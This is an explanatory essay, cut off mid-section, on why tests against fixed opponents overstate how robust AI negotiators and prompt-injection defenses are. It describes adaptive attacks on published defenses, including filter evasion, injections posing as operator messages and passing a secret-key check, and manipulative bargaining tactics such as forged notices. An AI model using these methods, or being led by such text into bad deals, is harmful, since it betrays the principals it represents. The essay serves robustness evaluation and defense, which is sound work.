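# Why tests against fixed opponents overstate how robust AI negotiators are

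## What a test against fixed opponents measures

An AI negotiator is a program that bargains over a price or contract terms for a person or firm, called its principal. Most recent ones are language models with written instructions and a short list of permitted actions. The model reads the other side's messages as text, so the other side can try to talk it into bad terms with false deadlines, invented rules, appeals to fairness, or sentences that the model mistakes for orders from its principal. Developers respond by adding defenses, such as new rules in the prompt, further training, or a person or second program that checks its deals. They then test the negotiator, usually against opponents that don't change in response to the defense. The score measures how well the negotiator does against those opponents, but does not guarantee that it would do as well against someone who studied the defense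 and looked for a way around it.

### Bargaining over one price

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used a simple bargaining game. A seller rents out one H100, a processor for AI work, for 24 hours. Providing it costs the seller 40, and the buyer values it at 80. Neither knows the other's number. They alternate for at most ten turns in total, and on each turn a player may send a free-form message, make a formal move such as proposing a price, or do both. If they agree on a price p, the seller gains p − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − p. If they don't agree, both gain zero.

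A party's outside option is what it gets without a deal, which here is zero. Its reservation value is the worst terms it can accept without doing worse than that, which is 40 for the seller and 80 for the buyer. Surplus is what a party gains from a deal beyond its outside option. The total surplus is 40 at any price, as *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) points out for a similar game. The price only determines how the parties split it. At 60, each side gets 20. At 42, the seller gets 2 and the buyer gets 38. At 30, the seller loses 10 and should have refused the deal.

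A language model plays this game through tool calls, which are structured commands that a simulator reads and carries out. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a prompt gives the model its role, its reservation value, the formula for its surplus and some advice on tactics. The model then reasons in private and issues commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices or quit. An offer of 50 commits the seller to that price, but writing "I might manage 50" in a message does not. Because offers are separate from messages, a program can compute each side's surplus without interpreting the chat. Manipulation through messages can therefore affect the price only by changing what the model decides to offer or accept.

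Models sometimes accept losing deals even when nobody has optimized an opponent against them. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides. As a seller in those, OpenAI's o3 never agreed to a price below its cost, while GPT-4.1 did so 2.3% of the time, the most of the five.

### Fixed opponents and adaptive attackers

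A fixed opponent follows a script, prompt or policy that was set without regard to the defense and does not change in response to it. The opponent may still be hostile. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six language-model agents negotiated over a building project with five issues, secret scores and a minimum acceptable score for each party. In one version, a party's prompt told it to sabotage the talks and isolate another party. This role was adversarial, but the researchers did not rewrite the prompt after seeing how the victims responded.

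*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent benchmark. Equations set the counterpart's probability of accepting an offer or walking away, and the size of its next concession; a language model only puts the chosen move into words. Six parameter settings produce six kinds of counterpart, including one named "Adversarial", which bargains hard and sends pressuring messages. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 episodes. Where a deal was possible, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, took 69% of the available surplus on average, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, took 19%. Most models earned least against the adversarial counterpart.

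The counterpart in this benchmark follows a fixed rule, under which its concessions depend partly on how the negotiator has been conceding. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the rule constant so that any difference in surplus between two models would come from the models' own play. The drawback is that a seller trained to disregard pressuring messages would keep receiving the same ones, in the same proportions, in every later episode.

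An adaptive attacker is an opponent developed against a particular defended negotiator, whether by search, training or rewriting. Wang and colleagues built theirs by automated search, starting from an ordinary buyer's prompt. They had a program write variants of the prompt, let each variant bargain with the unchanged seller, kept the ones with the highest average profit and repeated the cycle. Profit was the only signal guiding the search, which was given no description of manipulation.

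Whether an opponent counts as adaptive depends on which negotiator it faces. A buyer optimized against last month's seller is an adaptive attacker for that seller. Once the developer hardens the seller, that buyer becomes a fixed opponent. An adaptive test then requires a new attacker optimized against the hardened seller. This is easy to overlook when the old buyer was very good. Wang and colleagues distilled prompt rules from the most damaging transcripts and tested the hardened agents against the same attacker that had produced those transcripts, so the opponent in that test was fixed even though it came from a search.

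### The average over a test and the minimum over a class

Write $u(\pi, o)$ for the expected surplus of a negotiator $\pi$ against an opponent $o$, meaning the mean over all the ways their conversation might go. Let $o_1, \dots, o_m$ be the opponents in the test and let $\mathcal{O}$ be a wider class of opponents that contains them. The two quantities of interest are the average surplus over the test and the worst-case surplus over the class:

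$$A_m(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u(\pi, o_i), \qquad W(\pi) = \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}} u(\pi, o).$$

Every tested opponent belongs to $\mathcal{O}$, so $u(\pi, o_i) \ge W(\pi)$ for each of them, and a mean of numbers that are all at least $W(\pi)$ is itself at least $W(\pi)$:

$$A_m(\pi) \;\ge\; \min_i u(\pi, o_i) \;\ge\; W(\pi).$$

The average score against the tested opponents equals the worst case $W(\pi)$ only if every tested opponent is as bad for the negotiator as any in the class $\mathcal{O}$. A known attacker $a$ in $\mathcal{O}$ also gives only an upper bound on the worst case, because $u(\pi, a) \ge W(\pi)$. If a buyer holds a seller to a surplus of 2, for example, the seller's worst case is 2 or lower, but we don't know how much lower. If a search finds no damaging buyer, one may still exist.

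*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) derives the same inequality for classifiers. A test that covers only part of the permitted attacks understates the risk, and the paper constructs a case where the measured risk is zero and the true risk is one. In games, exploitability is how much more an opponent gains by playing its best response to a fixed strategy than it would under equilibrium play. Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains, so poker researchers used opponents they could compute and reported a lower bound on exploitability. Such tests therefore give only an upper bound on how well the strategy does against its worst-case opponent.

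Average performance is also much easier to measure than worst-case performance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that no such procedure exists for a worst case. They give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an adversary searching for it may find it immediately.

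The inequality holds for expected values, but a mean over twenty conversations has sampling error. A search that keeps the highest-scoring buyer will also tend to favor buyers that scored well by luck, so the winner needs to be retested in new conversations before its score is reported. Wang and colleagues used 20 for this. The class $\mathcal{O}$ also needs to be chosen carefully, because a buyer who refuses every price brings the minimum to zero without exploiting anyone.

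### Why the score comes out too high

In this invented example, a seller has a cost of 40, and its developer tests it against ten scripted buyers who value the item at 80. All ten use pressure language: a rival supplier charging 20, an offer that expires tonight, a notice supposedly from the marketplace. The undefended seller earns 12 on average, so its average price is 52 if every deal closes. The developer reads the transcripts and teaches the seller not to concede in response to deadlines, rival offers or claims of authority. The seller now earns 20 on average against the same ten buyers.

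Then somebody optimizes a buyer against the defended seller. This buyer has learned to avoid pressure language. It opens low, raises its bid by a unit or two at a time, thanks the seller for each step down and asks for one more to match its own. Nothing in these messages sets off the rule, and the seller follows the buyer down to 42. It earns 2. (The two manners are real enough: in the GPU game, the search by Wang and colleagues turned up urgent buyers with a cheaper supplier waiting, and also courteous ones who traded small concessions.)

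Here $A_{10}$ is 20 and $W$ is at most 2, so the test overstated the worst case by at least 18. The rule did raise the seller's result against those ten buyers from 12 to 20, and the 2 alone doesn't show that the rule was useless. To judge that, the developer would have to run an equally thorough search against the undefended seller. If that search found a buyer that pushed the seller to −15, the rule improved the result under attack by 17. If the undefended seller also ended at 2, the rule gave no benefit against buyers who adapt.

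The test overstates robustness partly because its ten buyers cover very little of what a buyer could say, and all ten threaten and hurry the seller. If the developer added ninety more like them, the average would be more precise, but the test still wouldn't measure how the seller handles patient flattery. This would be true even if someone had written all the scripts before the defense existed.

The developer wrote the rule from transcripts of the same ten buyers and kept it because the seller's score against them went up, so the ten are no longer a fair sample even of pressuring buyers. Suppose ten new pressure scripts from the same writer would bring the seller 16. Then 4 of the 20 came from tuning to the test, and the fall from 16 to 2 has to do with styles that no script contained. Carlini and colleagues warn that using one attack for both training and testing is likely to overestimate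 robustness, even if that attack was the strongest known before the training. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argue more generally, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, that the attacks in a test are a proxy for the true worst case, and that a developer may end up optimizing a model for the proxy. They cut the accuracy of several published image-classifier defenses to near zero by using a different family of search methods. Negotiators can acquire the same fault through training. Bergemann and colleagues, who trained two open-weight models by reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent, recommend more diverse training opponents, among other changes. Fresh scripts are an easy way to check for tuning, but they do little to broaden the styles tested if the same person writes them in the same style.

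Averaging also overstates robustness, even without a new opponent or any tuning. Another invented seller also scores 20. It earns 24 against each of nine buyers but loses 16 against the tenth, whose forged notice persuades it to sell at a price of 24. The mean is (9 × 24 − 16) / 10 = 20. Anyone who learns what the tenth buyer wrote can send it again, and the seller will lose 16 per sale. The mean hides this loss, although it appears in the developer's individual results.

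Even $u(\pi, o)$ is a mean over conversations with a single opponent, so a rare disaster can be hard to see in it too. A seller that errs once in a hundred conversations looks sound. But a buyer that can restart as often as it likes, and accepts a deal only when the seller errs, will eventually profit from an error. The buyer loses only time in the other ninety-nine conversations, which end without a deal.

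### What an attacker may know and what it may spend

A worst case means little unless we specify which attackers it covers. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organizes its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning along similar lines. In bargaining, the attacker wants profit. Its knowledge of the negotiator can range from none to a full copy.

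| The attacker knows | What it can do to the invented seller | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Try tactics that worked on other sellers | No-box |
| Past outcomes | Vary its messages from deal to deal and keep whatever lowers the price | Black-box |
| The defense's text | Read the rule on pressure language and write messages that fall outside it | Gray-box |
| The model's weights | Run a private copy and calculate which changes of wording move its answers | White-box |

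The names come from *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), but papers draw the boundaries between them differently. For instance, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) splits black-box access according to whether the attacker also sees the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only the finished text. Someone haggling with a company's AI sales agent normally sees only the finished text.

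Carlini and colleagues hold that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule that security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They consider it unreasonable to count on secrecy even where the attacker cannot see the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. The case for assuming that the attacker also knows the prompt rules seems strong for AI negotiators. A company can keep the model's weights on its own servers, but a buyer who tries a handful of phrases soon notices which ones have stopped working.

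Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, provided that the defender can replace them easily and that an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. The seller's cost doesn't fit these conditions neatly, because it has to stay secret but bargaining is largely an attempt to extract it. Some of the optimized buyers in the GPU game just kept raising their bids and asking for the seller's lowest price. An attacker who knows more can get closer to the worst case in fewer tries, although the worst case over all possible buyers stays the same.

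An attack budget is the number of tries, queries or training steps an attacker may use to find a strategy. Budgets vary widely. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds of search, keeping four prompts at a time and writing three variants of each, for at most 60 candidates. One standard method that Nasr and colleagues describe takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one short string of text that defeats a model's safeguards.

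Researchers differ on whether a defender should count as more robust when an attack takes more computation. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and say a defense is not secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. *Obfuscated Gradients* states that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. *Approximate exploitability*, however, proposes measuring an agent's strength by how much training an opponent needs.

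The cost of finding an attack deserves some weight when the target is a negotiator, because the attacker wants to save money. In the invented example, the learned buyer pays 42 where the scripted buyers paid 60, a saving of 18 per deal. If the search for its prompt cost 900, the savings would cover that after 50 deals. The search would not be worthwhile for a customer who rents one processor once, but a firm that rents one every day would be in profit within two months. The firm could also sell the prompt to other buyers, who would then not have to pay for a search.

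## Twelve language-model defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers first learned to distrust fixed tests while working on image recognition. Small changes to a picture, often too small to see, can make a classifier mislabel it, and many groups published defenses against such changes. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered pictures by fooling the classifier and the detector together. *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) described attacks that bypassed more published defenses, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked newer ones in 2020. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks were often enough to defeat such defenses.

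Kerckhoffs' principle, that the attacker knows the defense, comes from a work on military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Modern cryptographers go further and call a system secure only if every attacker within a stated limit on computing power would fail, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of yet.

By 2025 most people who proposed defenses for language models were testing them with either a fixed list of malicious prompts that had worked on older models or a general-purpose attack program, run on a small budget and not adapted to the defense. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, tailoring each attack to the defense's design. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, whereas most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

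Some of the twelve defenses guard against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce output its developer forbids. The others guard against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page, or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. Prompt injection is closer to bargaining, because a negotiator also has to read text from someone whose interests conflict with its principal's.

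### How the attacks worked

All the attacks repeat four steps. They propose candidate texts, score each one against the defended system, select the best and use those to improve the next proposals. Wang and colleagues' search for a more profitable buyer has the same form. Nasr and colleagues carried out the steps in four ways.

Gradient methods use the model's internal values to calculate which changes of wording would bring it closer to the forbidden output. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable for language and used them on only one defense. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained a separate language model to write attacks. It made five attempts per session, seeing the target's response and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions per case. Following Kerckhoffs' rule, they also gave it the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

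In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts, another graded the results from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best attempts. The attack could query the target up to 800 times. The last method was a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed their attacks and watched the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place.

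### Results by type of defense

The most comparable results come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. Its fixed test uses a single attack template. The search succeeds on a case if it finds at least one working attack within its 800 queries.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed template, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
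|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
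| MELON | Secret second run | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed template failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who relied on the template would have scored all eight setups as perfect, but the search broke the undefended model in three quarters of cases.

The results for the fixed template and the search differ partly because the template gets one try, while the search may get hundreds. The search seldom needed that many, though. Among successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the setup.

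Prompt-based defenses did little to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would close most of that gap. They also tested RPO, a protective prompt that its developers had optimized against a collection of known jailbreaks, and got past it in 98% of cases. In the competition, people's submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting than without it on four of six models. Some participants may have practiced on the undefended version first, but the result gives no sign that Spotlighting protected the models.

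A filter is a separate classifier that flags suspicious text before the agent acts on it, or suspicious output afterwards. The search received the filter's confidence score along with the agent's response, so it could look for wording that got past the filter and still manipulated the agent. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with a 71% attack success rate, but it also flagged so much harmless material that the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. PromptGuard barely affected either ordinary work or the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

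The remaining defenses depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The trained attacker found texts that passed the check and still switched the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same actions again, MELON attributes them to the outside text. Secrecy gave MELON only limited protection. On Llama 3.3, the search beat it in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the method.

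MELON's results also show how much a defense's apparent effectiveness depends on what one counts. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions in the competition from 11.1% to 0.4%. That is a large improvement if the typical attacker is an average contestant, but it is much less reassuring if one contestant's successful attack will soon be public.

Of the 29 cases that both the competitors and the search attempted, the search won 69%, while at least one person won each case. This comparison favors the humans, because a case counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of people succeeded. Among the individuals who attempted all 29, the best won 75%, and two others did worse than the search. Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained through self-play to attack its other models. According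 to OpenAI figures reported by Alice, a security vendor, the model found successful attacks in 84% of new scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

### Why training on known attacks did not carry over

Three of the twelve defenses, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, train the model itself to resist attacks. Their developers generated attacks in advance, by rules of thumb and by optimization, and hoped that a model trained on enough of them would recognize new ones. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. The trained attacker beat Circuit Breakers in every case and also beat StruQ.

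Ordinary machine learning works with a limited set of examples because later cases mostly resemble earlier ones. A spam filter trained on 10,000 advertisements for pills will probably catch the next one. But an attacker who gets feedback keeps trying until it finds a kind of text the training didn't cover, and language allows an enormous number of these. Most of the successful attacks on these defenses were texts written to look like messages from the system's operator.

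Nasr and colleagues point out that training on attacks computed in advance had already failed in image research. Searching for new attacks against the current model at every training step did help, but only against the kinds of attack that the search covered.

The training did improve robustness somewhat, if robustness is measured by the effort an attack takes. The search needed a median of 37 queries to break MetaSecAlign, a modified Llama 3.3, compared with 14 for the original model.

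*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried the same approach on a much larger scale. The team used several automated attack methods to produce many thousands of successful injections, paired each with a safe response, and included the pairs in Gemini 2.5's training data. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. These injections worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

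Shi and colleagues then optimized new injections against Gemini 2.5. The strongest method, which writes natural-sounding text, still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario where the attacker tries to extract a passport number through a shared calendar event. They write that without this second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

The 18% is an average over many old injections and several tools, however, while the 94.6% is for the best new injection in a single scenario. It is fairer to compare the same attack on the two models. The strongest method's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar scenario, but from 99.8% to 53.6% with email. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain some of the difference. A method that relies on strings of random-looking tokens dropped from 98.6% to zero on the calendar task.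 The training therefore worked well against gibberish but less well against plausible prose, which is what a negotiator normally reads.

An adaptive attack can also fail where an old one succeeds. Shi and colleagues tested eight other defenses on Gemini 2.0 with three attack methods each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, injections optimized against the defense did at least as well as those optimized against the undefended model, and in the other eight they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give the search a poor signal to follow without making the model harder to fool. They recommend testing with both kinds of attack, since a failed search could mean either that the defense is strong or that the search had a poor signal.

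### How many tries an attacker gets

One objection is that real attackers have limited budgets. They pay for their queries, they may not know which system they face, and a company can close the account of anyone who sends fifty strange messages. A defense that stops casual attackers and makes the others work harder may be enough for a business.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works at all, and they leave measuring the resources needed to break it to later research. They accept defenses that rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, if breaking them would take more computation than current technology allows.

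The results weaken this objection, since most successful searches took no more than about a hundred queries. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. An attacker can also find an injection once and use it on many victims. The objection still has some merit where each try carries a real risk of detection. Limiting each account to ten suspicious messages would have stopped most of these searches, unless the attacker had many accounts or a similar system to practice on.

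Some developers now report attack success rates by number of attempts, so readers can choose the number they find realistic. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports similar figures for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, from its system card, the testing document Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. When the model was operating a computer screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with extra safeguards. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

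Attack success rates for newer models are much lower. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen attempts on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. But the benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that people wrote in an earlier competition and that worked on several models. Additional attempts only use more attacks from this set, so these are still fixed opponents. Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable because that model was one of the competition's targets. The attacks were therefore partly adaptive for Gemini.

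The same system card cites Nasr and colleagues on the false sense of security that static benchmarks give, and adds tests with an automated attacker called Shade. In coding tasks, 0.56% of Shade's attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, it broke 13 of them at least once. Here too, the attacker had optimized against earlier models. In the tests with a computer screen, Shade optimized directly against the test cases and broke one of 14 scenarios. Anthropic considers these conditions deliberately generous to the attacker, since outsiders usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and risk detection with every attempt.

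OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, in training GPT-5.6 Sol and reports six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injection, according to The Hacker News (2026). On the Gray Swan benchmark in a system card from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, the two models were almost level, at 20.0% and 20.8% within fifteen attempts. The figures don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of injection, but they suggest that the improvement was narrower than the sixfold reduction implies.

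Attack success rates now vary widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within fifteen attacks ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Schneier (2026) discusses the Opus 5 figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* and argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. That seems a fair reading of the evidence if "specific cases" also means the particular attackers used in the test.

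### From leaked data to a lower price

An injection meant to make an agent send an attacker a passport number usually either works or fails. In bargaining, a buyer may bring the seller down to 58, 50 or 42, so a success rate means little until somebody decides which price counts as a defeat, and it is simpler to report the surplus.

Graded outcomes also make the attacker's search easier. Shi and colleagues found all-or-nothing success hard to optimize because they couldn't tell how close a failed attempt had come, so they had to devise a substitute score. But one attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to raise such a score by repeating a phrase, which revealed nothing about the defense. An attacker optimizing a buyer can use the price itself, because a lower price is the goal. A drop from 52 to 51 means the search is making progress. Adaptive attacks may therefore be easier to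 find against negotiators than against email agents, even if each success brings in less.

A negotiator is also harder to defend because it can't ignore what the other side says. An email agent can ignore all instructions in outside text without losing much, since nobody has a good reason to hide commands in a stranger's calendar. Some systems come close to this by having the model settle its plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of the retest because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases, though they add that the approach suits only a limited range of tasks. It suits bargaining poorly, because a seller that settled every move before hearing from the buyer would just be posting a price. To bargain, the seller has to respond to the buyer's offers, and a buyer who mentions a cheaper supplier may be telling the truth.

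A filter against pressure would lose sales for the same reason, and so would a prompt rule that tells the negotiator to distrust pressure. Hard bargaining is legitimate, and many customers who push for a discount will still pay a profitable price. A filter that flags legitimate messages as often as PIGuard does would turn many of them away. A fixed limit in ordinary code would lose fewer of these sales. If the program that carries out the seller's offers rejects any price below 40, a buyer can't get a sale at 30, whatever they write. However, the limit doesn't stop a buyer from getting the price down to 42.

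Security researchers have good reason to judge a system by its worst case, because one leaked password can do lasting damage. But a firm can tolerate a seller that gives up 18 too much to one customer in a thousand, as long as other customers don't copy that customer.

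## A 2019 negotiation agent attacked by opponents trained against it

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) had already found the same contrast between old and new attacks in bargaining. They attacked a negotiator with sentences that had worked in earlier conversations and with opponents optimized against it, then hardened the negotiator and ran the attacks again. The negotiator was a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. It had learned to bargain from a few thousand short chats about books, hats and balls. A current language model would probably not make some of the kinds of mistakes it made, so the study is more useful for comparing tests than for predicting how today's negotiators fail.

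### The target and its practice partner

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built the target agent at Facebook and described it in *Deal or No Deal?*. Two players see the same five to seven items and must divide them. Each player has a private value for each item, and these values add up to 10 across the whole pile. The players chat until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. Both score zero if the records conflict or if a player ends the talks without a deal, which is allowed after ten turns.

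The score is therefore an agent's gain over walking away, which scores zero, and no agreement can leave it worse off. Unlike haggling over a single price, dividing the items can also change the two sides' combined score. In one conversation, a model took the book and the hat, worth 10 to it, and left a person with three balls worth 6.

Lewis and colleagues first trained the network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then used reinforcement learning to raise a copy's score in conversations with the original. They kept the original fixed because, when both networks kept learning, their language drifted away from English.

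This practice partner was a fixed opponent, and scores against it were a misleading measure of the training. The average score against it rose from 5.4 for the imitation model to 7.1 for the trained agent, but the average against people fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3. People reached a deal with the imitation model 76.5% of the time, but with the trained agent only 67.3%. The trained agent often rephrased the same demand every turn, which worked on the practice partner, but many people preferred getting nothing to agreeing.

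*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the data. About 80% of the human conversations ended in a deal, so a network that imitated them agreed to almost anything, including in one case a division worth zero to it. When the researchers instead trained an equally selfish agent against an uncompromising partner, the share of conversations with people that ended without a deal fell from 19.8% to 9.7%. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly (5.58 and 5.90), but their human partners' average rose from 4.70 to 6.18.

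### How the attackers worked

Cheng and colleagues define robustness as worst-case performance against any feasible opponent. They measured each attack by the attacker's average lead (its score minus the target's) over 2,000 random scenarios. A lead can range from −10 to 10.

The trained attacker learned by reinforcement learning, much as the target had, but its reward was its lead over the target instead of its own score. That reward is higher for a 6–2 division (a lead of 4) than for an 8–5 division (a lead of 3), although a buyer interested only in profit would take the 8. The attack is black-box, but it uses the target's score, which depends on private values that a real counterpart would not see.

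The replay attacker reused the last sentences an attacker had spoken in high-reward conversations. It bargained normally for three turns, then inserted one of these sentences in the fourth if the talks were still going.

The white-box attackers used the target's weights to rewrite a sentence during the conversation. A program took an ordinary sentence and found the word whose blanking out moved the target furthest toward a bad decision. It then tried every word in the vocabulary in its place and kept the best. Cheng and colleagues allowed only two replacements, to keep the sentence readable. In the "reactive" version, the new sentence had to make the target end the talks at once and record a division that favored the attacker. In the "preemptive" version, it had to make the target lower its demand in its next reply, after which the attacker ended the talks.

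Combined attackers tried both versions at every turn. If neither worked, one kind spoke normally and waited for a better moment, while the other inserted a replayed sentence.

### Replayed sentences failed and trained opponents succeeded

The replay attacker trailed the reinforcement-learning agent by 1.19 points, 5.65 to 6.84. It did worse than an ordinary copy of the agent, which tied with it. A developer who tested only with replayed sentences would have found no weakness in the agent. But the trained attacker beat the agent by 2.32 points, the reactive attacker by 4.95 and the better of the combined attackers by 5.78.

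Cheng and colleagues say replay failed because item values and conversation histories differ so much between conversations. For example, a sentence that won the hats doesn't help an attacker who needs the ball. This problem didn't arise with the injections that Shi and colleagues replayed on Gemini, because they asked for the same kind of secret every time. Replaying random sentences is a weak test even compared with other fixed tests, which explains part of the gap between −1.19 and 2.32. A stronger fixed test would have run a whole attacker trained on one agent against another agent.

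One conversation with the trained attacker shows the kind of mistake it had found. The two agents were dividing one book, four hats and one ball, and the target had asked for the ball and a hat. The attacker replied "take book you get rest", and the target answered "deal". The most likely reading gives the target the ball and all four hats, worth a total of 8 to it. Instead, the target recorded that it would get only the book, worth 2, and the attacker scored 9. In a conversation with the reactive attacker, the target had asked for the balls and the book. The attacker wrote "i need the balls and fine book", and the target ended the negotiation and recorded nothing for itself.

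In these cases the target misread what the two sides had said, rather than being persuaded that a bad deal was good. Such misreadings should be less common where a deal requires a formal offer and acceptance, as in the H100 game.

The strength of the attack also affects which of two agents looks more robust. The trained attacker led the imitation model by 4.25 points and the reinforcement-learning agent by only 2.32, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement-learning agent is more robust. Against the combined attackers, the difference almost disappears. One led the imitation model by 5.83 points and the reinforcement-learning agent by 5.78. The other led them by 5.62 and 5.70, a slightly larger lead against the reinforcement-learning agent.

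Cheng and colleagues report in their abstract that the attacks reduced the agent's average advantage from 2.68 to −5.76. Their results table gives 5.78 for the strongest attack. The 2.68 figure is the agent's lead over the weaker imitation model it had practiced with. Its lead over a copy of itself was close to zero, so a fairer estimate of the fall is about 5.8 points rather than 8.4.

### What happens when every conversation ends in a deal

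The attackers did not record a division of their own. Each attacker automatically got whatever the target did not record for itself, so the two sides could not disagree about the division, and every conversation under attack ended in a deal. Cheng and colleagues chose this rule to test the target's decisions, and it is a reasonable way to find out how bad a division the target will record.

However, the rule makes the attacks look more profitable than they would be under the original game, where a greedy attacker risks getting nothing because the other side leaves or the records conflict. When two copies of the reinforcement-learning agent bargained, 24% of their conversations ended without agreement. In the book-and-hats conversation, an attacker under the original rules would have had to guess that the target had misread its message, unless it had white-box access and could calculate this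 from the weights.

The rule also complicates comparisons with ordinary play, where failed deals count as zero. In the conversations with its own copy that ended in a deal, the target averaged about 6.5, which is about 1.8 points more than the 4.79 it averaged against the trained attacker. Counting failed deals as zero lowers its average against the copy to 5.00, which makes the attack's effect look small. The attacker's lead of 2.32 combines the target's loss with the attacker's gain, but only the loss matters to the target's principal.

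Every attacked conversation ended in a deal, so the study also doesn't show whether the target would have walked away from a bad one. Walking away would have gained it nothing in this game, because the outside option was worth zero and scores couldn't be negative. A seller with costs to cover can lose money on a deal, and would then do better to walk away.

### Training the target against its attacker

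To harden the target, Cheng and colleagues set up a contest between two networks. Write $\theta$ for the target's weights, $\phi$ for the attacker's weights, and $S$ for the average scores. The aim is

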